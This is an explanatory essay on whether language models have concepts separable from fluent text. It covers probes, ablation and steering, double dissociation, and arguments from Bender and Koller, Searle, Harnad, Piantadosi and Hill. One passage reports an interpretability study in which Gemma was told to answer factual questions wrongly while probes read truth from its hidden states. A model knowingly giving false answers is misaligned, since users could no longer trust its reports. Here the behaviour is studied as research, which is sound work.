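# Can a language model's understanding of concepts be separated from its fluent language generation?

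## How a language model works and what it would mean to separate concepts from language

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use these calculations to write answers one small piece at a time. The answers are fluent, in that the grammar is right and the words fit together. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether such systems also have concepts, so that a sentence about a river draws on some internal representation of rivers and not only on patterns in how the word "river" is used. If the systems do have concepts, these might form a distinct part that someone could inspect, remove or build separately, or they might be too mixed up with the process of producing sentences for that to be possible.

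### From text to the next token

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The splits need not match units of meaning. GPT-3 has a single token for "940" but splits "941" into "9" and "41".

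The model then converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is the same whatever the surrounding sentence. The embedding is the starting point for the hidden state, the list of numbers the model holds at one token position and one layer. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers.

Every layer makes two additions to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attention can carry information about "class" to the position of "it". A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position by itself and adds its own result. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from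 the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, layer ℓ computes

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Apart from some rescaling between steps, the last hidden state is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added to it. This makes it easy for experimenters to remove one contribution, or add their own, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

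At the end, the model takes the dot product of the last hidden state and a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. The program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the whole procedure again.

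An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers a language model uses in its computation. In pretraining, the procedure adjusts them over trillions of words so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Post-training adjusts them further, using sample conversations and people's rankings of answers. This training objective does not determine what the model's hidden states contain, so researchers have to examine the hidden states to find out. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a system trained to predict tokens cannot do anything more sophisticated, because this confuses the objective that shaped the system with a full description of what the system does.

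### Concepts, words and definitions

"Concept" here means an internal representation of a thing, kind or property that many different operations of the system can use. A concept is distinct from the words used for it, since "bank" can express two concepts and a single concept can be worded in many ways. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which a text may name or describe as San Francisco's most famous landmark. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, the company's researchers found a feature that responded to many such descriptions, in several languages, and to pictures of the bridge.

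A concept is also different from a definition, which is a piece of text. A model might produce a good definition simply because its training data contained hundreds of similar sentences. Conversely, most people can tell a chair from a stool but would struggle to define either.

Barez and colleagues use a looser notion of a concept, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that people may not have a name for. Requiring that many operations use the concept is stricter. A hidden state that carries information about rivers should matter when the model picks the next word, but also when it translates the sentence or answers a question about where the man was standing. A pattern that only raised the probability of the word "river" would not qualify.

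Researchers usually look for a concept along a direction in the space of hidden states. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that some features lie along directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all do. The weak hypothesis has good support, but Barez and colleagues list a series of counterexamples to the strong one, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

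### A worked example with three numbers

A simplified model might have hidden states of three numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "fish" and "pay". Suppose that, for the text "He went down to the bank to", its last hidden state is (2, 1, 2). The model multiplies each of these numbers by the matching number in a word's stored list and adds the results to get the word's logit. The list for "fish" is (1, 1, 0), which gives 2 + 1 = 3, and the list for "pay" is (0, 0, 1), which gives 2. Softmax converts these logits into probabilities of 73 percent for "fish" and 27 percent for "pay".

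Suppose the concept of a river lies along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). A probe is a simple function that researchers train on labelled examples to detect a property in hidden states. Here it takes the dot product of the hidden state (2, 1, 2) and the river direction, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.0. If sentences about money score near zero, a score of 2.0 indicates that the river concept is present in the hidden state.

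Unlike a probe, an intervention changes the hidden state to test the effect on the output. Ablation removes the river direction by subtracting 2.0 times that direction, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2) and brings the probe's reading to zero. The logit of "fish" drops to 0.2 and its probability to 14 percent. Steering instead adds the direction to the original state. Adding it at strength 2 gives (3.2, 2.6, 2), and the probability of "fish" rises to 98 percent.

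Suppose a second probe subtracts the second number from the first and separates past-tense sentences from present-tense ones without error. Its direction is (1, −1, 0), and its output here is 1. The direction has a squared length of 2, so ablation subtracts half of it. This leaves (1.5, 1.5, 2), and the logits are still 3 and 2.

| Hidden state | River probe | Logits (fish, pay) | Probabilities (fish, pay) |
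|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: (2, 1, 2) | 2.0 | 3.0, 2.0 | 73%, 27% |
| River ablated: (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 0.0 | 0.2, 2.0 | 14%, 86% |
| River steered: (3.2, 2.6, 2) | 4.0 | 5.8, 2.0 | 98%, 2% |
| Tense ablated: (1.5, 1.5, 2) | 2.1 | 3.0, 2.0 | 73%, 27% |

Tense could be read, but it did not affect the choice of word. In the last row, removing tense also changed the river reading from 2.0 to 2.1, because the two directions are not quite perpendicular. The same problem occurs on a large scale in real models. A space of 4,096 numbers can have only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but it can have vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Beckmann and Queloz describe how models use such directions to represent extra features, which causes some interference between them.

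In a real model, an experimenter usually intervenes in a middle layer, so the change passes through many more layers before it reaches the logits. It can still alter the output drastically. When Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet answered a question about its physical form by identifying itself as the bridge.

### Why a probe shows less than an intervention

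In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. For each concept, they had a language model write thousands of sentence pairs on a shared template, one with the concept and one without. "I aim to reach a million followers this year" implies ambition, while in its partner someone only needs the followers to see something. When applied word by word to a story, the ambition probe rose above its threshold when the new words implied ambition and fell back when the story turned to something else. Probes with fewer than 80 adjustable numbers still did well, which makes it less likely that the probe itself had learned the concept. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes other probes that have recovered the grammatical structure of a sentence, and even the correct answer when the model was giving a wrong one.

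A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The probe can detect something that is only correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. Later layers may not use the information at all. A flexible enough probe can even fit noise, so careful researchers also train it on randomly assigned labels and count only how much more accurate it is on the real ones.

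Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read and what affects a model's answer. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to judge true or false and instructed it to answer wrongly. They used an existing probe to read truth from the model's hidden states. They then split these states into features using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features once by how closely they lined up with the probe and once by how strongly they moved the model's answer. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features. Ablating features from both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random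 features flipped 1 percent.

When the team ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the margin was narrower, at 12.2 percent for the shared features and 8.5 percent for those that only the probe ranked highly. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but they shifted the answers less than the shared features did and the probe's reading much more.

The reverse mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a case in image models that count objects. Probes could recover little about the count from some middle-layer states, but swapping those states between images changed the model's answer.

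Interventions also have weaknesses. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues proposed checking probes by ablation, which means removing the information a probe reads and testing whether the model's predictions get worse. Predictions may hold up even if the model uses that information, because models often store the same information in several places. They may also get worse because the ablation removed something else along with its target. Steering can work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, and a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another.

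*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) develops a deeper worry that directions may track the answers a model is about to give, and look like concepts only where those answers match human labels. The toy model's river direction passed both tests, but the table doesn't rule out that it is a "say fish" direction. Trying it on other tasks where a river matters but the word "fish" doesn't come up would distinguish the two. This is the reason for requiring that many operations use a concept.

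### Three questions in one

To ask whether concepts can be separated from fluent language is to ask at least three things.

1. Does the model represent concepts at all? Probes and interventions bear on this, provided they cover many tasks and wordings.
2. Can concepts and fluency be damaged independently? This is a question about how a trained model is organised, and ablation is the main tool.
3. Can someone build a separate component for concepts, into a language model or alongside it? This is a question of engineering.

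The answers to these questions can differ. A model might represent rivers well, but along a direction that its grammar also depends on, so that removing the concept would damage the grammar. The model would then have a concept that can't be separated from its fluency. Damage might also wipe out a model's facts and leave its grammar intact when those facts were only memorised strings. The damage would then have separated memorised text from fluency, rather than concepts. An engineer who builds a working concept component has shown that such a design is possible, but not that ordinary models are organised that way. Similarly, engineers might still be able to build a separate component even if researchers found no natural division in existing models.

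### Damage that spares one ability

Researchers who study brain injury have long asked the second question. In the debate about language models, it arises from the distinction between formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. The question also motivates recent experiments that use a method called the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to find the concepts active in a model and then suppress them.

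The classic evidence that two abilities are separate is a double dissociation, a term the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. One patient fails at one task but manages another, and a second patient shows the reverse. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two famous cases. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, but his long-term learning was normal. KF's case, unlike HM's, did not fit the leading theory of the time, which held that memories reach long-term storage through short-term storage.

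HM's case alone would have been much weaker evidence, because the task he failed may simply be harder than the one he could do. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice imagined a patient who can still read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder for the same reading system to process, so damage to that system affects them first. The patient's loss would not show that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

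Differences in how tasks respond to damage can even produce what looks like a double dissociation. Suppose a language model uses a single mechanism for grammar and reasoning. Its grammar score stays at 95 percent until half of the mechanism is gone and then collapses, while its reasoning score falls one point for every percent of damage. At 30 percent damage, the model scores 95 on grammar and 70 on reasoning. At 80 percent, it scores perhaps 5 on grammar and still 20 on reasoning. Each damaged copy is better at a different task, even though both tasks depend on the same mechanism. The clue is that the lightly damaged copy does better than the other on both tasks. The pattern to look for is therefore a crossover, in which copy A does better than copy B on grammar and B does better than A on reasoning.

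The objection is especially strong for language models. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, damaged small neural networks and found that frequent and regular items survive the most damage, because training repeatedly reinforces them in the same way. Subject-verb agreement is among the most frequent and regular patterns in text, while a fact about a minor town is neither frequent nor regular. We should therefore expect random damage to erase knowledge before grammar even in a single undivided network.

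Even a clear double dissociation doesn't prove that two abilities depend on separate components. As Shallice noted, two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a double dissociation, yet nobody thinks vision has a separate module for each spot. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett obtained apparent double dissociations by damaging a network with only one mechanism. They explained these as the two tails of a bell curve, since if a network is damaged many times, some results will show much more harm to one ability and others much more harm to the other. Davies replies that a double dissociation supports separate components when they explain the pattern better than rival accounts do, even though it doesn't logically entail them.

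Some rival explanations are easier to rule out in a model than in a patient. Neuropsychologists have to assume that all healthy brains share one architecture and that an injured brain does not reorganise itself. Both assumptions hold automatically for copies of one model whose weights stay fixed. An experimenter can also repeat the damage thousands of times and see the full distribution of results. She can remove equally many components at random, a control that *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses to tell a targeted effect from general disruption. It is harder to rule out that the damage has put the model into a state unlike any it had in training. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) therefore treats such damage as a stress test of the model's behaviour and does not infer a component's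 normal function from what goes wrong without it.

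## The view that language models have form without meaning

Several linguists and philosophers deny that any system trained on text alone has concepts. In their view, such a system learns which words tend to go together but not what the words are about. If they are right, it has no understanding of concepts to separate from its fluency, so an experimenter could not damage its concepts while sparing its grammar.

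### Bender and Koller's argument

The best-known statement of the view comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. By meaning they mean a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use the expression to get across. "Open the window!" might pair with the wish that someone open a particular window. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

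1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

They illustrate the third premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A finds the reply sensible, but only because she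 supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has. The octopus has no idea what she means and cannot help.

Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. One completion was advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals". They thought this task would be beyond any pure language model, but larger models trained in the same way soon learned to add.

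A common objection is that the octopus story assumes what it sets out to prove. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that the octopus lacks understanding by definition, because the definition requires communicative intents, which the octopus is not given. On this objection, the first premise is only one way to define meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) offers an alternative from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who distinguished the thing a word refers to from the word's sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. A model might capture sense without reference, and on some theories a word's role among other words is enough for meaning.

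Bender and Koller also assume the outcome of the bear scene. They argue that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But even without having seen a coconut, the octopus might work out from years of messages that coconuts are hard, sticks are long and bears dislike being hit, and combine these facts in a new reply.

### Traces of the world in text

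The most direct reply is that form does carry enough information. What people write about coconuts depends partly on what coconuts are like, so the patterns in their text depend on the world as well as on English. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys evidence that a model trained only on text and another trained only on images arrange their embeddings in similar ways. A linear map, which rotates and stretches one space, closely aligns the two. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses whether such shared structure could amount to representing the world.

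The evidence shows that text preserves much about how things resemble each other. However, a researcher finds the map between the two spaces by looking at both, and the octopus has access to only one. Bender and Koller can also accept the result, because they already grant that neural networks capture similarity in meaning, which they call a weak reflection of meaning itself. The remaining dispute is whether a system needs an independent link to coconuts to have a concept of them, or only an internal representation that it can use in many ways.

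Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, worked out mathematically how much meaning form leaves open. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance and C the context, which includes the earlier conversation as well as the physical setting. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H, and split it as follows:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

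The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even with the context, and the second is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. If "I'm at the bank" is equally likely to be about a river or a building, and the context always settles which, then the left side is 1 bit, all from the second term. Anyone who has only the sentence will be right half the time, and no amount of training can improve on this.

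Cheng and Cotterell proved a ceiling of this kind for any representation of an utterance. They tested it on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out a pronoun that viewers can infer. The predicted ceiling on accuracy in naming the pronoun from the line alone was about 93 percent. None of the six models they tried exceeded it, or did much better than the 85 percent achieved by guessing "I" whenever the pronoun was missing. Models trained on images as well as text had no real advantage.

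The same limit would apply to a person who read one subtitle without seeing the film. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model gets less out of a text than a human reader does. In a long document or conversation, much of the context is also text, and the model has access to it.

### Program code without its outputs

Bender and Koller give a second example. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs, and then asks it to execute a program. Bender and Koller agree that the test is unfair, and say that this is the point, because the code does not include information about what it does. In a companion example, a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

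Real code does include some of this information, because programmers write unit tests, which specify the output a function should give for a certain input. This challenges the premise that the training data contains only form. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems too strong. If a test specifies that add(3, 5) should return 8, a model that predicts 7 gets a worse score in training, even if nobody equipped it to recognise tests. Calculating what the function does would help the model predict such numbers in new cases.

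### Stochastic parrots

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They describe a language model as a system that strings together forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that the output still looks meaningful because readers habitually imagine a writer and what that writer wants to say, even when there is no writer. On this account, readers supply the coherence they find in the text.

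"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also claims that the text a language model generates does not rest on any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. This is a claim about the language model's internals, and it goes further than denying communicative intent, since a system could have a detailed model of the world without intending to communicate anything about it.

Bender and Koller support the view with experiments on BERT, a model Google released in 2018. Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension. Its score fell to chance when they added negated versions of the items so that single cue words no longer predicted the answers. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by how many words they shared. On sentences where this overlap was misleading, it scored well below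 chance.

These results show that a high score can come from shortcuts, and readers' tendency to see meaning in fluent text is a good reason to distrust an impression of understanding. But that tendency cannot explain success that does not depend on a reader's interpretation, such as writing a program that works. The best reply to the parrot argument is therefore that the reader does not always supply the coherence.

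Another reply is that the argument no longer describes the most capable models because, as Cheng and Cotterell note, they no longer train on text alone. Developers also use images, people's ratings of answers and feedback on whether a task succeeded. This contradicts the premise that the training data contains only form, but not Bender and Koller's reasoning. They accept that a system could learn meaning to the extent that its data includes such grounding.

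How much the extra data adds is debatable. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, observes that a model trained on captioned pictures might connect "dog" with kennels that happen to appear beside dogs. He also argues that training on people's ratings only shifts the distribution of words towards those the raters like. That seems less true of feedback from running a program, because the result depends on what the code does, and the Java example lacked that information.

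### The Chinese room and the dictionary

The philosopher John Searle had attacked a much stronger target forty years earlier. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program that answered questions about stories, such as whether a man ate the burned hamburger he refused to pay for. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he would understand none of the Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running the program does, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

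Searle's premise is about computation rather than training data, so extra data would not change his conclusion. When critics proposed putting the computer in a robot, he replied that some of the Chinese symbols he receives might come from the robot's camera without his knowing it. He also assumes from the start that the system behaves perfectly, so no test of what a system can do would count against his argument. Bender and Koller, by contrast, expect the octopus to fail eventually.

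According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system, and the combination of man, rulebook and notes may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he contained the entire system, and still not understand a word. He says that a second subsystem inside the man would not understand Chinese either, since it would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". This assumes that the rules only pair symbols with other symbols, but rules good enough for the man's answers to pass for a native speaker's might also have to keep track of restaurants and hamburgers.

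Searle allows that the story program has a "representation" (the quotation marks are his) of what people know about restaurants, but he denies that it understands the stories. His conclusion is therefore compatible with a model having concepts but no understanding.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, explains what a system with only form is missing and how it could get it. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. His solution is to connect some basic words to the senses. A learner who sees many horses picks out the features that distinguish them from other animals and attaches the name "horse" to those features, then does the same for "stripes". The learner can then recognise a zebra from the description "horse with stripes" without ever having seen one. Most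 words can thus be grounded through a smaller set of words connected directly to the senses.

Unlike Searle, Harnad accepts behaviour as evidence. He asks whether a system can distinguish, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A model with image input can do some of this, and its developers can reply that its words no longer connect only to other words. Harnad's dictionary analogy also fits neural networks imperfectly, because he defines symbols by their arbitrary shapes and says neural networks are not symbol systems. A language model's token numbers are arbitrary, but training gives related words similar embeddings.

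### Intentions and borrowed meanings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use ambiguity to defend a version of this view. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that only the speaker's intention determines which is meant, and that a model has nothing comparable because it encodes "bat" as the same vector in both cases. The embedding is indeed the same, but the later hidden states for "bat" can differ depending on the preceding words, such as "The vet examined the" or "The cricketer swung the". This does not settle whether the difference works anything like an intention.

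Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a speaker can refer to something without having had any contact with it. Someone who has just read the name "Peano" on an unreliable website can say something false about Peano while knowing nothing else about him. They argue that the words in a model's training data also have a history of use that fixes what they refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that someone who picks up a name from others must intend to use it as they do. A person who names a pet aardvark Napoleon, for example, isn't using the name to talk about the emperor. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "Peano" in a model's output could refer to Peano without the model having any concept of him.

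### The bare model and the system around it

Shanahan makes a narrower point about belief and takes no position on meaning. The bare model only calculates probabilities for the next token, while a chatbot is a larger system that also picks tokens, keeps a transcript and takes turns with the user. When a user asks a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda and it answers "Burundi", the bare model has calculated that "Burundi" is likely to come next, just as "little" is likely after "Twinkle, twinkle". Shanahan accepts that the bare model encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but denies that it has beliefs, because it cannot check its words against the world and revise them.

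*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) rejects the view that chatbots are "just" next-token predictors. It argues that talk of belief becomes more appropriate as engineers add image input, web search, the ability to run code and finally a body. A robot can look to see whether a pot is full of water, which a simple chatbot cannot do. The distinction between the bare model and the system around it also matters for building a separate concept component, which could be added to the system without changing the model.

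Shanahan's most contestable claim is that the bare model's mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sequences it predicts. The best reply is that a mechanism can track truth without access to the world at the moment of use. True sentences tend to agree with each other, which could help a model predict them. Tiwari and colleagues found features in Gemma that correlated with truth and influenced its answers. Shanahan could respond that such features track what is presented as true in the training text, and that the bare model cannot discover when the text is wrong.

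### What the view predicts

If models learn only patterns in how words are used, their performance should depend heavily on wording. It should drop when a familiar problem appears in unfamiliar words, when experimenters remove helpful cues, or when a situation is as new as A's encounter with the bear. Models might also define a concept well but fail to apply it.

Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Lupyan (2025) points out in *Large language models have learned to use language* that models have since passed the test. But those chatbots had also been post-trained, so their success does not refute a prediction about systems trained only on form.

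When a model succeeds at a task, defenders of the view can also decide that the task requires less understanding than they thought. Bender and Koller consider a translation system trained on separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. They write that if it became as accurate as a system trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. Defenders can respond this way to success at any task, so evidence about how a model works internally is especially useful.

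The view predicts that a model's hidden states follow wording. Two descriptions of the same bridge, or the same sentence in English and Chinese, should have similar hidden states only as far as the statistics of their words explain. Steering the model along a supposed river direction should make words such as "fish" more likely but have no consistent effect on other tasks. If language models have no model of the world, experimenters should also fail to find an internal record of a story's situation that they can edit to change the model's later answers. Clusters of related words would not count against the view, because its defenders already accept them. Damaging the model might still erase some abilities before others, but the split should be between common and rare word patterns rather than between fluency and concepts.

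## The view that predicting text requires learning concepts

Other researchers think that a program cannot predict text very well without representing what the text is about. What people write depends partly on the world, so a program that represented the situation a text describes would predict the next word better than one that only tracked which words tend to follow which. On this view, a program learns concepts as part of learning to write fluently.

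Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning concepts from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produced the moon's movements. Text records only part of how people use concepts, but mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a many-dimensional physical system from a record of just one quantity. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

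### Predicting a word from a hidden topic

The mathematical version of the argument treats what a text is about as a hidden variable z, which the predictor cannot observe. Let x be the text so far and y the next word. If x affects y only through z, then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z) p(z | x)

For each possible value of z, the formula multiplies the probability of the word given that value by the probability of that value given the text so far, then adds the products.

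Suppose that half the texts containing "went to the bank to" are about rivers and half are about money, and that the next word is always "fish" or "pay". The next word is "fish" in 90 percent of the river texts and 10 percent of the money texts. Without other clues, the probability of "fish" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Now suppose the text also contains the word "mud", which is four times as common in river texts. The odds that the text is about a river rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8, and the probability of "fish" rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If "boots" is also four times as common in river texts, and is independent of "mud" within each topic, then a text with both words has odds of 16:1 of being about a river, and the probability of "fish" is about 0.85.

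In training, a model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that ignores the clues always gives "fish" a probability of one half, so its average penalty is 1 bit. A model that tracks the topic has an average penalty of 0.83 bits in texts that mention mud and 0.60 bits in texts that mention mud and boots.

A program could also get these probabilities by memorising how often "fish" followed each combination of clues. But twenty clue words have over a million combinations, and the program would never see most of them in training. A program that tracks the topic needs to store only one number per clue and can handle combinations it has never seen. It can also use the same topic probability to predict later words, such as "rod" or "cheque". A model therefore doesn't have to represent topics, but when texts vary a lot, doing so takes much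 less storage and training data than memorising.

### Evidence that models track hidden variables

Researchers can test this with artificial data, where they know the hidden variable. They often use a hidden Markov model, a process that switches between several hidden modes and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the mode. An ideal predictor would keep a probability for each mode and update it after every token. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, hold these probabilities in their hidden states after training only on next-token prediction. The hidden states also carry information about tokens further ahead, which makes sense because two modes may differ only in the probabilities they give to later tokens.

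*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) describes tasks that a model provably cannot solve by memorising. Small transformers matched the correct probabilities to within about a thousandth of a bit. Multilayer perceptrons of the same capacity did worse by orders of magnitude.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a test closer to real language, in which a hidden variable switched among eight values. The trained model's hidden states contained a noisier version of the ideal predictor's probabilities. The model outperformed a control model that had seen the eight values just as often, but only after the first switch, which suggests that its advantage came from learning how the values follow one another.

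The evidence for ordinary text is thinner, because nobody knows its true hidden variables. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for groups of features arranged the way such probabilities would be. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

### Concept Component Analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derived a more general link between hidden variables and hidden states. They define concepts as hidden variables z₁ to z_ℓ, each with a fixed set of possible values, such as the tense, topic or sentiment of a text. Let f(x) be the hidden state from which the model calculates its logits. If the model predicts the text as well as possible, then under certain conditions

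f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

The brackets contain the log-probabilities of every value of every concept, in one list. A is a fixed matrix that mixes these numbers, and b is a constant. In the bank example with mud, the list would be −0.22 for a river and −1.61 for money. Their difference is 0 without clues, 1.39 with mud and 2.77 with mud and boots, so each clue adds the same amount. This could explain why concepts often lie along directions, since evidence for a concept would move the hidden state further in the same direction.

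The proof requires three conditions:

1. The model's stored lists of numbers for different tokens vary enough to span the whole space of hidden states.
2. The text so far almost settles the value of every concept, so that the remaining uncertainty H(z | x) approaches zero.
3. The probabilities of the concepts given one token hardly differ from those given another. The distance between them must shrink faster than 1/|log(1 − e^(−H(z | x)))|.

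The condition on the stored lists is easy to meet, but the other two are more demanding. The bank example violates the requirement that the text settle every concept, although tracking probabilities is useful precisely because the topic is uncertain. The example also violates the condition on tokens, because a river is 90 percent likely given "fish" and 10 percent likely given "pay". Liu and colleagues defend this condition by observing that each token is relevant to only a few concepts. But the distance for all concepts together is at least as large as the distance for any one of them, so a single strong association can violate the condition. The theorem is best seen as an idealisation that may or may not describe real models.

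Liu and colleagues tested it on small models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families. They trained a network to undo the mixing and compared the results with estimates based on 27 pairs of texts that differ in one concept. The average correlation was roughly 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. But they derived these estimates from the same theorem, so the agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are log-probabilities. Their method also tended to do better on 113 classification tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

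In this framework, tense and plurality are concepts in the same sense as topic. The hidden state therefore mixes grammar with subject matter, as one would expect if one process produced both. But the equation also implies that someone who knew A could separate them, though this would require extra assumptions if there are more concepts than numbers in the hidden state.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

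Even if a model tracks a hidden variable for rivers, a critic can deny that the variable means anything. Piantadosi and Hill answer with conceptual-role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. Their example is a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, so nobody learns the concept by seeing every kind of stamp. Something is a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

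Likewise, most people who use the equation f = ma know little about what force and mass ultimately are, but they know how force, mass and acceleration are related, and their thoughts about them aren't meaningless. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. On their account, Bender and Koller's octopus is missing part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, just as people once used the concept of water without knowing that it is H₂O.

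Text can preserve much of a concept's role, as an experiment with the text-only model GPT-3 illustrates. Patel and Pavlick gave the model a few examples that matched names of reddish colours to numerical colour values, and it could then predict the values for blues. It had apparently learned from text how colours are related, and needed only a few examples to connect these relations to the numbers.

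One problem for the theory is that different things can be related in the same way, so structure alone may not determine what a concept is about. Another is that a concept's role includes the inferences it allows, which word statistics may not capture. Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with "true" and "false" in the right way. A model that has learned a fact in the form "A is B" may fail to produce it in the form "B is A" (the "reversal curse"). By their standard, a model that fails this way has learned less than the full role.

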